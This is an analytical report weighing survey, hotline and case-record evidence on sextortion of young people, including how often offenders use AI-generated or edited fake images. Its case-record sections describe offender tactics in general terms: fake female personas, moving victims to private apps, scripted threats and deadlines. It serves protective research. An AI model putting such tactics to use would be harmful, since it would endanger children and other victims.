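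The evidence that the kind of offender has changed is somewhat more convincing. About 65% of the Australian victims had met the offender only online, as had 61% in Thorn's survey, compared with 14% and 27% in two earlier American surveys that Wolbers and colleagues cite. The two recent surveys agree closely despite using different wording in different countries, and the higher share fits the arrival of strangers seeking money. But a survey that attracts more victims of strangers would also produce a higher share, so this is supporting evidence at best.

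Surveys that ask whether someone has *ever* experienced sextortion are also slow to show change, because a person threatened in 2019 still counts in 2026. Differences between age groups can hint at a recent change. Thorn cites a rate of about 22% for 18- to 24-year-olds in the ten-country survey, well above the 14.5% for all adults, even though the younger group had been adults for seven years at most and older respondents for decades. Either the yearly risk had recently risen, or people face most of their risk in early adulthood and older respondents had forgotten or had grown up before smartphones. Asking about the past 12 months would give clearer evidence of change. In the Australian survey, about 3.1% of respondents had experienced sextortion in that period. If researchers repeated the question every year with the same recruitment, a real surge should show up quickly.

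### How many threats involve a fake image

Two surveys give very different figures for fake images in sextortion. In the Australian survey, 41.4% of the 220 victims said the material had been "digitally manipulated". In Thorn's survey, 13% of the 285 victims said someone had used AI to create a deepfake nude of them.

The standard formula for a rough 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. It gives about 35 to 48% for the Australian figure and 9 to 17% for Thorn's. These intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. They are also too narrow, because the formula assumes a simple random sample and doesn't account for the weighting of Thorn's results or any bias in who joins a panel.

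Wording probably explains much of the gap. A victim could call an image "digitally manipulated" if an AI tool generated it, someone pasted their face onto another body by hand, or an offender cropped a real nude and added text. Thorn's answer option is much narrower and requires victims to know how the offender made the picture. Even a victim who knows a picture is fake can't easily tell whether AI or ordinary editing software produced it. The Australian figure is therefore likely to overstate the use of AI, while Thorn's could be too high or too low.

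The ten-country survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect the results. Umbach and colleagues report that 8.0% of adults said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. They cite 1.2% for deepfakes, from another paper by Umbach that appears to use the same respondents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2.2% for what seems to be the same survey, probably because that figure also includes people whose fake images someone shared or used in a threat. On either figure, the broader wording identifies several times as many victims.

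In the survey, men reported altered images more often than women (9.4% compared with 6.6%), although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI-made intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. Some of the men may have been reporting crude jokes. Across all the forms of abuse in the survey, men were more likely than women to say they were fine with what happened or found it funny.

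Timing is another reason to doubt that AI accounts for most of the Australian figure. About 91 victims reported manipulated material, but only 60 had experienced any sextortion in the year before the survey. Even if all 60 were among those 91, roughly 30 others must have had their last incident before mid-2023. AI nudification tools existed then but were less widely available, so some of the cases probably involved older editing methods.

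Still, it is plausible that a high share of threats don't involve a real nude from the victim. In the Australian survey, 25.1% of those who had ever shared an intimate image had experienced sextortion, compared with 6.1% of those who had not. Together with the overall rate, these figures imply that roughly four in ten victims had never shared one. Similarly, 52% of victims in Thorn's survey said they had not knowingly given the offender the image. Offenders often used secret recordings, screenshots or pictures of somebody else. AI is only one way to threaten someone who never sent a picture, and these surveys suggest that older methods were already common.

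A newer Australian survey, conducted by the Australian Cybercrime Observatory in early 2026, asked 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 more directly about AI. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026), a statement from an Australian member of parliament, gives the main result in its title. The one-in-four share covers image-based abuse as a whole, so it can't be compared with the 41.4% or Thorn's 13% to show a fall or a rise. The statement also reports that at least one in 25 young Australians had experienced AI-related online sexual victimisation or had a close friend who had. Including friends makes this figure a poor measure of prevalence, because several respondents may know the same victim.

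Ipsos I&O listed photoshopped images, sexual deepfakes and AI-made sexual images as separate experiences, which avoids combining every kind of editing in one answer. But these questions were separate from the one on sextortion, and a victim may not know which category fits. It would probably work better to ask sextortion victims first whether the scene in the picture ever took place, which they know, and then how they think the offender made the picture and how sure they are.

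## Hotline reports: how fast the numbers are rising

Hotlines publish figures every year or half-year, so they can detect a change long before surveys that ask whether people have ever experienced sextortion. The main hotlines all report a steep rise. Offenders may be blackmailing more people, more victims and companies may be reporting it, or staff may be recognising sextortion in cases they would once have filed under something else.

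### The main counts

The longest series comes from NCMEC, which began tracking financial sextortion of minors in 2022. Reports more than doubled in 2023, then grew by about 35% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, when they averaged 137 a day. By August 2026, NCMEC had received more than 40,000 reports for the year, according to *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion*, an Associated Press article in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. At that pace, the year's total would be about 60,000 if the figure includes all of August, or about 69,000 if it only runs through July.

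| Year | Financial sextortion reports | All online enticement reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | not tracked | 44,155 |
| 2022 | 10,731 | 80,524 |
| 2023 | 26,718 | 186,819 |
| 2024 | more than 36,000 | about 545,000 |
| 2025 | more than 50,000 | 1.4 million |
| 2026, to August | more than 40,000 | not available |

NCMEC counts all sextortion as online enticement, which means communicating with a child online to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. The 2024 enticement figure is an estimate based on the 2025 total and growth rate.

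The year 2022 is a safer starting point for the series than 2021, which some accounts use. In Children and Screens' *Teen Sextortion*, the analyst Paul Raffile compares 139 reported cases in the US in 2021 with 36,000 in 2024. Comparing the 139 with NCMEC's figure for 2022 would give a 77-fold rise in one year, but the 139 cases are from the US and NCMEC's reports come from all over the world. NCMEC also did not count financial sextortion separately in 2021, and many such cases may have gone unnoticed among that year's 44,155 enticement reports. Even the 2022 figure may be too low, because staff were still learning to recognise the pattern.

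In June 2021, the IWF and the helpline Childline launched Report Remove, which lets under-18s in the UK report nude or sexual images of themselves and have them blocked. In 2025, analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 reports and found signs of sextortion in 394 of them, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* announced that by mid-2026, the year's sextortion reports had already exceeded the 2025 total.

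Two British newspapers misreported how fast these reports were growing. The IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) says sextortion made up 34% of confirmed reports in 2025, up from 23% in 2024. Both percentages are shares, but The Guardian's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026) describes the 394 reports as "34% higher than in 2024", and The Independent's *Record number of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026) gives an increase of 23%.

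The actual increase was much larger, at roughly 166%. Analysts confirmed imagery in 642 reports to the service in 2024, and 23% of those, about 148, were sextortion reports. Across all its channels, the IWF gives a rise of 127%, to 397. Its total of 748 for the past three years implies about 176 reports in 2023 and 175 in 2024. The British count therefore barely changed in 2024, while NCMEC's grew by a third. The next year, the British count more than doubled.

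Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received more than 3,300 sextortion reports in 2025, 86% of them from males. This count probably misses many children, because eSafety directs under-18s to a separate national centre. Women's Agenda's *Sextortion is rising and eSafety says Big Tech isn't doing enough* puts complaints from July to December at 2,206. If both figures count the same thing, eSafety received about twice as many reports in the second half of the year as in the first.

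The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints from people of all ages in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of the roughly 64,000 complaints where the person's age was known, 18% came from people under 20 and 34% from people in their twenties. Reported losses averaged about $115 per complaint for people under 20 and $2,400 for people aged 60 or over.

The FBI figures are hard to compare over time because the categories differ. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported 54,936 complaints of "sextortion and other forms of extortion" for 2024, while the 2025 figure covers sextortion alone. The 2025 figure also can't be added to NCMEC's total, because the FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions about minors to NCMEC that year, and these could be counted twice.

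### How an incident becomes a report

Companies file over 99% of reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. In 2025, they filed 21.2 million, and the public filed about 170,000. A company can report a case of sextortion only if it learns of it, perhaps because the victim complained or a detection system flagged the offender's messages. The company then sends NCMEC whatever information it has, and NCMEC reviews the report and makes it available to police. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total, so one large company can shift the total by changing how it detects or reports abuse.

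The number of reports can differ from the number of victims. If a boy meets a blackmailer on one app and receives the threats on another, both companies might file a report, and his mother might file a third. But a company may also file one report about an account that has threatened dozens of boys. Nobody has published the average number of victims per report, so 50,000 reports could represent more or fewer than 50,000 children.

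Report Remove's count depends more on the child. Children can anonymously submit up to 50 images or videos at a time and can make several reports. Analysts classify a report as sextortion mainly because the child mentions it, though sometimes the imagery shows it, as when an offender has written threats across a picture. If a child is too ashamed to mention the blackmail and the imagery doesn't show it, the IWF handles the report as usual but doesn't count it as sextortion. The count also leaves out images that fall short of the legal threshold, and a child whose blackmailer is bluffing may have no image to submit. The 394 reports are therefore a low estimate of how many British children need help, and the number could rise simply because children tell analysts more.

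### New reporting rules

US companies have long had to report CSAM when they become aware of it. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended this duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. Online platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), which attributes the increase to the law. Trafficking itself is very unlikely to have increased twelvefold in two years.

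Enticement reports grew more than sevenfold over the same period, but financial sextortion reports didn't quite double. The law seems to have affected them much less, possibly because many of these cases involve a nude image of a minor, which companies already had to report. Half-yearly figures nevertheless suggest that it had some effect. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025), from an American anti-trafficking charity, gives NCMEC's figures for the first halves of 2024 and 2025. The IWF's *Child sexual extortion cases in the UK soar* (2025) gives British ones for the same months. Subtracting them from the yearly totals leaves estimates for the second halves:

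| Period | Financial sextortion reports to the CyberTipline | Sextortion reports handled in the UK |
|---|---:|---:|
| January–June 2024 | 13,842 | 89 |
| July–December 2024 | more than 22,000 | about 86 |
| January–June 2025 | 23,593 | 153 |
| July–December 2025 | more than 26,000 | about 244 |

Financial sextortion reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline rose by about 60% between the first and second halves of 2024, just after the REPORT Act changed the law, and then grew much more slowly. British reports, which mostly come from children and so don't depend on an American reporting duty, didn't rise until 2025. We would expect this pattern if the Act caused part of NCMEC's jump, but it isn't proof, because the British numbers are small and NCMEC may have revised its half-year figures later.

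The law is a weaker explanation for growth since then. NCMEC received roughly a fifth more reports in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024, and the same law was in force throughout both periods. Companies may still have been adapting to it, but the continued rise in 2026 makes it harder to believe that the law accounts for all of the growth.

### Encryption and duplicates

End-to-end encryption, by contrast, lowers the count, because only the sender and recipient can read a message and the company can't scan it for threats. Meta, which files more reports to NCMEC than any other company, finished making this encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024. NCMEC told the Associated Press that encryption contributed to a 19% drop in its reports that year. Financial sextortion reports still rose that year, and might have risen further if companies could have seen more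 messages.

Offenders also move victims to other apps, and NCMEC says many now do so sooner. It also says some encrypted services report little or nothing. Victims can still report these cases themselves, but the companies that supply most of the data may be missing a growing share of the crime.

Duplicates affect the CyberTipline's overall total more than its count of sextortion reports. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Companies can now bundle many reports about the same viral item into one, which lowers the total even if just as many people share the item. Bundling should have little effect on the number of financial sextortion reports, because each new victim usually means new images.

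### Publicity and reporting tools

People are more likely to report a crime if they know where to go. The IWF promoted Report Remove by working with police and producing materials for schools, and thinks this probably contributed to the rise in 2025. The IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* announces prizes for one of its campaigns after young people's reports to the service rose by 77%. If the campaign caused much of that rise, the additional reports are a sign of its success and shouldn't count as evidence of more abuse.

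Comparing sextortion with everything else that children report to the same service is a rough way to allow for publicity. Confirmed reports with no sign of sextortion rose 58%, from about 494 in 2024 to 781 in 2025. If publicity caused all of that increase and had the same effect on blackmail victims, it would have raised sextortion reports from 148 to about 234. The actual figure was 394, about two-thirds higher. British children therefore probably faced more sextortion in 2025, though some of the publicity may have reached blackmail victims in particular, and children may also have become more willing to mention the blackmail.

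New reporting tools can have a similar effect. eSafety found that WhatsApp, iMessage, Discord and Google Messages still had gaps in how users could report abuse, and that some services had no dedicated category for sextortion or child abuse. If those services added one, recorded cases would probably jump.

Changes to apps can also create opportunities for crime. After TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages in 2025, Canada's hotline received sharply more reports of financial sextortion on the platform, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Offenders may have found new victims there, or they may have moved from other apps. A hotline would need combined figures for all platforms to tell which happened.

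### Suspected fakes in Report Remove

Since 2025, children using Report Remove have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. They did so in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed the imagery was illegal in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 ones. By coincidence, the IWF also handled 397 sextortion reports across all its channels in 2025, but that is a different set of reports.

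The option for suspected fakes covers nudification tools and other AI, but also computer-generated imagery and any other kind of image editing. It also relies on the child's judgement. Boys often send the IWF collages in which an offender has combined a real nude with a photo of the boy's face, his contact list and a written accusation. A boy could reasonably call such a picture manipulated even though the nude is real.

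The reports of suspected fakes also cover more than sextortion. For example, a girl can report a fake nude that her classmates shared, even if nobody has demanded anything from her. The IWF hasn't published how many reports involved both a suspected fake and sextortion, but its totals show that at most 221 of the 394 sextortion reports in 2025 (56%) could have involved a suspected fake. The true share could be far lower, and the totals don't rule out zero.

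Suspected fakes arrived about twice as fast in early 2026 as in 2025. The new option may explain part of the increase, particularly if the IWF introduced it partway through 2025. Sextortion reports also arrived at least twice as fast, since their six-month total exceeded the previous year's. The increase in suspected fakes therefore doesn't show that fakes became more common among sextortion cases. Readers could check this only if the IWF published how many sextortion reports in each period included a suspected fake.

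The FBI's figure for AI is much lower. Only 1,764 of the 89,129 extortion complaints it received in 2025, or 2%, mentioned AI, whereas 21% of all reports to Report Remove involved a suspected fake. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that British children encounter ten times as much AI. The FBI counts extortion of every kind, including many cases with no image, and relies on people to mention AI. Report Remove deals only with sexual images of children and lets them report an image as fake. The FBI also warns, in connection with investment scams, that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved.

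### What NCMEC's "generative AI" reports contain

The sharpest rise in AI figures comes from the CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these reports measured AI-assisted abuse, it would have increased more than 300-fold in two years.

Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which filed 1.1 million after detecting possible CSAM in its own AI training data. The material may have been on the internet for years before Amazon collected it, so these reports don't show that anyone used AI to abuse a child. NCMEC says they contained nothing that police could act on.

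NCMEC divides the remaining reports as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Suspected abuse material in training data, from other companies | more than 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it from an uploaded file and a written instruction | more than 30,000 |
| Users altering abuse material with AI, without a written instruction | more than 145,000 |
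| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| AI involved in an unknown way | more than 133,000 |

The table adds up to about 330,000 reports, roughly five times the total for 2024, so the increase isn't only due to Amazon. About 182,000 of these reports concern users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, including people who altered existing abuse images. This is serious evidence that offenders use AI to produce such material, but none of the categories is sextortion. An image company can often see what a user uploads and generates, but usually not whether the user later sends the result to a child with a demand for money.

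NCMEC's staff know of cases in which a child refused to send a nude and the offender then generated one and used it to demand real images. But a social media company that reports such a threat may not know how the offender made the picture, so the case can easily enter the statistics as ordinary enticement. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

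The category's growth mainly reflects how many AI companies look for abuse material and how they report it. NCMEC named Amazon, Character Technologies (which runs a chatbot service), Invoke AI (an image-tool company) and X.AI (Elon Musk's AI company) among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence. It saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026. If a company started sending fewer but more detailed reports, the total could fall while the evidence improved.

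A useful count would show how many sextortion reports involved a fabricated image, how staff knew it was fabricated, and whether the offender also had a real one. NCMEC's published figures don't include this information.

### Why hotlines see mostly boys

Boys and men accounted for 98% of sextortion reports to Report Remove in 2025, 95% in the 2026 figures and 86% of eSafety's reports. Thorn's *New study shows financial sextortion schemes targeting teen boys on the rise* (2024) reports that 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17 in the CyberTipline reports from August 2022 to August 2023 that Thorn studied with NCMEC. However, surveys find broadly similar rates for both sexes.

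Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of sextortion that reaches a hotline. Male victims face more demands for money, and the Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research highlights nature of sexual extortion experiences among Australian adolescents* notes that they were also more likely to be targeted by someone they had never met. A boy threatened by a stranger has an urgent reason to ask for help and no relationship to protect, while a girl may have to report her boyfriend. Companies can probably also detect financial sextortion more easily, because eSafety's investigators keep seeing the same scripts and images in different scams.

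Hotlines also record recent cases rather than lifetime experience. Data from the Australian survey of 16- to 18-year-olds can be used to adjust for both differences. The survey found that 4.2% of young men and 2.3% of young women had experienced sextortion in the past year, and that 79% of male victims and 34% of female victims had faced a demand for money or other valuables. If those shares also hold for recent victims, about 3.3% of young men and 0.8% of young women faced financial sextortion that year. Men would then make up about 81% of these victims, which is close to eSafety's 86% even before allowing for any difference in willingness to report.

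That still leaves a gap between 81% and Report Remove's 98%. Girls do use the service, and 21% of the images analysts confirmed in 2025 showed girls. But analysts record sextortion based on evidence such as threatening collages and chat logs, which are typical of the financial form. A girl who sends in an image without explaining that someone forced her to make it won't appear in the sextortion figures. The IWF also finds coerced images of teenage girls already circulating online, where no victim has come forward to describe the threat.

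Hotline trends therefore mostly reflect financial sextortion of boys. A rise in demands for images from girls, or in threats by partners, could barely affect them. Counts of AI-made abuse imagery have risen over the same period, but they mostly concern girls. The IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, and girls appeared in 98% of those where analysts recorded age and sex (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

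## Case records: how offenders work and how demands escalate

Unlike yearly totals, records of individual cases can show what happens between an offender's first message and the end of the threats. They also show what offenders managed without generative AI, which helps set the baseline. Their main weakness is selection, because victims, companies, police and journalists each record different cases.

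### Four sets of records

Thorn's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), written with NCMEC, is the largest study of cases involving children. The researchers sampled CyberTipline reports from four two-week periods a year between August 2020 and August 2023. These periods contained more than 15 million reports of all kinds. The researchers started from cases NCMEC's analysts had labelled as sextortion, used machine learning to find more, and checked the results by hand. In the last year of the data, they found an average of 812 sextortion reports a week, 556 of them clearly or probably financial.

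The researchers counted 4,366 reports in the 2022 samples as sextortion, but NCMEC's analysts had labelled only 44% of them that way. At the rate in these samples, a full year would bring about 28,000 sextortion reports, more than twice NCMEC's count of financial sextortion for 2022. Non-financial cases explain some of the difference, but it still adds to the evidence that the 2022 count was too low, which makes later growth look too steep.

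Edwards and Hollely's *Online sextortion* (2023) analyses 23,705 anonymous reports that victims had submitted since 2013 to Scam Survivors, a web forum about online fraud. More than 19,000 described a financial motive and only 25 a sexual one, as expected on such a site. The forum publishes nothing about the victims, and its rules may discourage under-18s from reporting. Submissions fell from a peak of over 400 a month to about 20 a month in 2023, so only 517 reports date from 2022 or later. The study therefore mainly shows how blackmailers worked before generative AI.

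The most recent cases come from *Seksuel afpresning på digitale platforme* (Rasmussen and Poulsen, 2026), a master's thesis written with the Danish police's special crime unit. It examines 334 cases of financial sextortion, which are all those police registered between 11 December 2025 and 28 February 2026 except six they had misclassified. Most began with a report to the police, and a few with a notification from NCMEC. The two students coded the files together rather than separately, so nobody can check how often they would have disagreed.

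In *Cyber Sextortion* (2022), O'Malley and Holt used news articles and court documents to study 152 offenders and identified four types. One type targets minors, another breaks into computers to steal images, and a third consists of current or former partners. The fourth lures strangers, often in other countries, into sexual encounters online and then demands money. O'Malley told MSUToday (2020), their university's news site, that most victims were minors and female, but offenders who wanted money almost always targeted men.

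Court and news records mostly cover offenders whom the police can reach. Rasmussen and Poulsen report that Danish police have shelved 79% of the sextortion reports received since 2019, and link this to limited police cooperation with the countries where many offenders live. Financial blackmailers abroad are therefore likely to be rare in court records, even if they are common. *Constructing Offender Typologies From Judicial Data* (2026), which offers the first quantitative typology of sextortion offenders, probably has the same gap.

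### How offenders obtain an image and apply pressure

Offenders in the records of financial sextortion use much the same method. The offender usually makes the first contact (in 81% of the forum reports that covered this point) and poses as a young woman. The offender's name was female in 88% of the cases where Edwards and Hollely could infer a gender from it. But the names victims had to send money to were more often male, which suggests that many of the "women" were men, although some payees may have been money mules.

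The conversation then usually moves to a private messaging service. In Wolbers and colleagues' Australian survey, half the victims of online strangers said the offender had asked them to switch. Across all the forum reports, the most common route was from Facebook to Skype, but by 2022 Instagram had become the most common place both to meet and to continue talking. Despite this change in services, Edwards and Hollely found the tactics "remarkably standardised".

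Offenders often get the image by offering to exchange pictures. This happened in 82% of the CyberTipline reports that included how the offender obtained the image, though 69% of all reports lacked this information. In the Danish cases, offenders most often threatened to send the image to family, peers or the public. They also set deadlines, demanded constant contact and exaggerated the consequences, which leaves a frightened teenager little time to ask for help.

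Thorn and NCMEC found near-identical threats in reports from different victims, as if offenders were working from scripts. An offender who already has a working script gains little from a chatbot that can write threats. AI might help more with the earlier conversation, where replies have to fit the victim, but the records contain the least detail about this stage. Rasmussen and Poulsen found that the police files mainly documented the blackmail and contained little about whom offenders had pretended to be or how they had won trust.

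The languages offenders use are an indirect clue to whether they rely on AI translation. In the CyberTipline sample, 36% of reports with chat logs involved a language other than English, but most of the data predate the wide use of chatbots. In Denmark, most of the conversations were still in English in the winter of 2025–26, when AI systems could easily write Danish, so these offenders evidently weren't using AI translation much. But most young Danes read English well, so offenders had little need for it. A country where fewer teenagers know English would be a better test.

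### How offenders organise and learn

The most recent account of offenders in Nigeria is an investigation by the Associated Press and Frontline, which found that blackmail scripts and tips circulate openly online and among friends, the Daily Sitka Sentinel reported in November 2026. More than 90% of Nigerian workers lack stable, formal jobs, and many people see online fraud as a temporary way to get by while they finish university or look for legitimate work. Adedeji Oyenuga, a criminologist at Lagos State University, told the reporters that being a Yahoo Boy was a source of pride rather than shame. The reporters also found that offenders moved money across borders through gift cards and money mules' PayPal accounts. PayPal said it had deleted three mule accounts that the reporters identified shortly after their creation.

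A newcomer in this setting can easily learn from friends, so the baseline for measuring AI's effect is already high. Written instructions are not new either. Edwards and Hollely cite earlier research showing that some tutorials for eWhoring, a fraud based on simulated sexual encounters, already discussed adding blackmail.

Where offenders appear to live depends on the dataset. Of the CyberTipline reports that Thorn and NCMEC could link to a country, 47% were linked to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire, though the country recorded is sometimes the victim's. In the forum reports, 48% of the payment addresses were in the Philippines, rising to 63% in reports from 2022 onwards. Offenders in different countries may target different victims, since the CyberTipline reports cover children and the forum reports probably cover mostly adults. Reports linked to Côte d'Ivoire more often involved threats of jail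 and demands for constant contact, which would make sense if offenders learn from others nearby.

Some offenders work alone or in loose groups, while others work for organised businesses. Rasmussen and Poulsen summarise a BBC report on a site in Lagos that resembled a call centre, where offenders shared fake profiles, scripts and victims' contact details. They also cite accounts of scam compounds in Asia, where captors force trafficked workers to commit online fraud, including sextortion. The alleged extortion ring in FinCEN's American court case also fits the organised category.

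Nobody has measured how many offenders fall into each category. Most of the evidence comes from police and journalists, and police are more likely to notice a large operation than a student with one phone. Offenders who agree to interviews may also exaggerate their success or their poverty. The mix matters for estimating AI's effect, because only a business with paid staff can save on wages by automating conversations.

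### How soon the first threat comes

In the Australian survey, 45.9% of victims received the first threat less than a day after first contact, and 28.6% received it within about three hours. But for 20.5%, it came after more than a month. Among young men, 62% received the first threat within a day, compared with 37% of young women. The share was 57% among victims who had met the offender only online and 25% among those who had met the offender in person.

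Even 25% seems high for offenders the victims had met in person, since most people have known a partner or classmate for longer than a day. Some respondents may have counted from the start of the conversation that led to the threat. If so, the survey overstates how quickly known offenders turn to blackmail.

Thorn's 2025 survey measured the time to a threat from a later point, when the victim shared the image, and covered only the 124 victims who had knowingly shared one. Among them, 17% received a threat within a day and 37% within a week. Threats came within a day for 29% of those who knew the offender only online and 7% of those who knew him offline. These intervals are longer than those for the Australian victims, even though we would expect the later starting point to make them shorter. Thorn's victims faced far fewer demands for money than the Australian ones, which probably explains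 much of the difference.

These intervals limit how much time a fabricated image could save. A blackmailer who already makes a threat within three hours of the first message would save at most three hours per victim. Speed alone is also a poor sign of AI use, because fast threats were already common.

### Whether victims comply, and what happens next

In the Australian survey, one in five victims complied with a demand, and the rate was almost the same whether they had met the offender in person or only online. Compliance depended more on what the offender demanded. About 18% of victims sent money or something else of value when the offender demanded it (20 of about 111), while about 35% sent more images when the offender demanded those (34 of about 96).

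Thorn's survey shows a similar pattern across more kinds of demand:

| Demand | Victims who faced it | Victims who did it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Send more sexual images of themselves | 39% | 18% |
| Meet in person | 31% | 14% |
| Stay in or return to a relationship | 25% | 14% |
| Pay money | 22% | 7% |
| Take part in sexual activity online | 19% | 12% |
| Send sexual images of someone else | 17% | 10% |

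Victims were least likely to meet demands for money, and roughly one in three of those who faced such a demand paid. Teenagers may have little money to send, but they can always take another picture. The two columns come from separate questions, so a few victims may have done something that the offender never demanded. Still, both surveys suggest that counting only payments would miss much of the compliance. Older victims were less likely to comply. Among those who were 16 or 17 at the time, 61% did none of the things the survey listed, compared with 34% of those aged 12 or younger.

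Victims paid in 30% of the Danish police cases, a higher share than among the Australian victims who faced financial demands. People who have lost money have more reason to go to the police, so police files probably overstate how often blackmail succeeds. The CyberTipline figure of 38% is even less reliable, because it covers only the 8.9% of reports that described any effect on the victim. Edwards and Hollely could not estimate the share who paid, because victims on the forum were not asked about payment.

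Offenders generally settle for less than they ask. In the CyberTipline reports, the median largest demand was $390 and the median largest payment was $100. In the forum reports, the median demand was $700 overall. It rose from $500 in 2013 to $1,000 in 2020, then fell to $700 by 2023. Of the 20 victims in the Australian survey who sent money or something else of value, 13 sent $50 worth or less.

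Michigan State University's *Exposed and Exploited* (2025) warns that threats often continue and intensify after a victim complies. Thorn and NCMEC found further demands in 27% of the reports that mentioned payment, and they cite a Canadian study of Reddit posts that found them in 93%. The 27% figure is probably too low, because some victims report before the next demand arrives and others don't mention it. The 93% figure is probably too high, because people whose blackmailer stopped after one payment have less reason to ask strangers for advice. The figure in Thorn's earlier survey, from before the wave of financial sextortion, was 64%.

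The surveys provide less evidence about the order in which demands change. Thorn asked what the offender wanted but not which demand came first. In the Australian survey, only about one victim in ten faced demands for both money and images, so switching from one to the other seems uncommon. Offenders appear more often to escalate by demanding another payment or another picture. Demands for images of a friend or sibling are an exception, because they can lead to the abuse of another child. In Thorn's survey, 18% of victims who knew the offender offline sent such images, compared with 6% of those who knew him only online.

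More than half of the Australian victims (55%) received threats at least daily. About a third had experienced sextortion more than once, including 38% of young women and 23% of young men. Victims weren't asked whether the same offender had come back, so this figure includes both victims whose partners resumed their threats and victims targeted by unrelated strangers. Some victims also lose money to people who offer to help. *Think twice before accepting help with removing images online for a fee*, an alert from Canada's child-exploitation hotline, Cybertip.ca, describes self-styled hackers and reputation firms that charge sextortion victims to get images back or remove them.

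### How often offenders carry out their threats

Only 17% of victims in Thorn's survey knew that the offender had carried out a threat, and 12% knew that he had distributed the image or their personal information. Offenders who did so usually shared it with someone the victim knew, and only 1% of victims said the offender had posted the image online. Offenders whom victims knew offline were more likely to distribute images or information than those they knew only online (24% compared with 6%).

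Case reports give a similarly low figure. Thorn and NCMEC found 1,837 reports that named a platform where the offender threatened to share the image, and 102 of those (about 6%) confirmed that he had shared it. Both figures are minimums, because an offender may share an image without the victim finding out or after the victim has filed a report.

A blackmailer who wants money has some reason not to share the image, since he loses his leverage once everyone has seen it, but a former partner who wants revenge has less reason to hold back. The records don't show how often offenders carry out threats to share fabricated images. An offender who can make another fake in minutes might be more willing to share the first one.

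### Threats without a real image

Thorn and NCMEC found that 31% of sextortion reports mentioned how the offender had obtained the image. In 11% of those, the child had sent nothing and was threatened with a "fake or inauthentic" image. The 11% is their best-known figure on fakes, but it amounts to about 3.4% of all the sextortion reports. In most of these cases, the offender had a picture of someone else, often without a visible face, and claimed it showed the child, with no AI or editing involved.

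AI and editing together therefore accounted for less than half of the 11%, or under 1.7% of all the reports. The true share could be higher, because many reports were too short to mention where the image came from. It could also be lower, because Thorn and NCMEC relied on victims' accounts, and some victims may have found it easier to say that an image was fake than to admit sending it. The data end in August 2023, so they don't measure how common AI fakes have become since.

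The Danish cases better reflect the recent past. Rasmussen and Poulsen found that offenders still obtained images mainly by manipulating victims into providing them, rather than by hacking or faking. This was true even though they defined faked images broadly, counting any case where the victim said they had shared nothing and that the image showed someone else or came from AI. The thesis also cites the police unit's view that cases involving AI-made fakes had risen markedly.

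In a stronger warning in October 2026, Cybertip.ca said that offenders used to coerce or trick young people into sharing explicit images, but were "increasingly bypassing this step" by making fakes with AI (Desai, 2026, *AI is being used to make sexualized deepfakes of teens*). They often needed only a profile picture. Many of the teenagers who contacted the hotline said they had paid.

A warning like this is good evidence that offenders are using a tactic on real victims. Teenagers' accounts also show that some people pay even when they know an image is fake, which the theoretical arguments could not settle. But the warning gives no counts, so it doesn't show what share of offenders skip the first step or how quickly that share is growing. The reported payments can't be used to calculate a success rate either, because teenagers who ignored a fake had less reason to contact a hotline.

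Hotlines also issue alerts to prevent harm, so they have good reason to warn people before they are certain. Cybertip.ca has warned of new tactics before. Its *Alarming escalation in sextortion tactics targeting teens* described threats to send images to victims' schools, and an alert listed with its *Fake images cause real harm* said that offenders were superimposing teenagers' faces on sexual images. A series of alerts will always look like an escalation, because hotlines issue them when tactics change.

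In CTV News' *'Tip of the iceberg'*, a police investigator in Alberta, Canada, gave a similar account of growing reports of scammers who use AI-generated images to blackmail young people. Her account is useful as a second source, but she and Cybertip.ca may be describing some of the same cases.

The Danish and Canadian evidence can both be accurate. The Danish cases ended about seven months before the warning, and offenders may have changed their methods in that time. Fakes could also have been increasing fast from a low level, as the Danish police's impression suggests. If fakes rose from 2% of cases to 10%, for example, hotline staff would see five times as many, but nine in ten victims would still face a threat that didn't depend on a fake.

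## Records of AI tools in use: nudification services and chatbots

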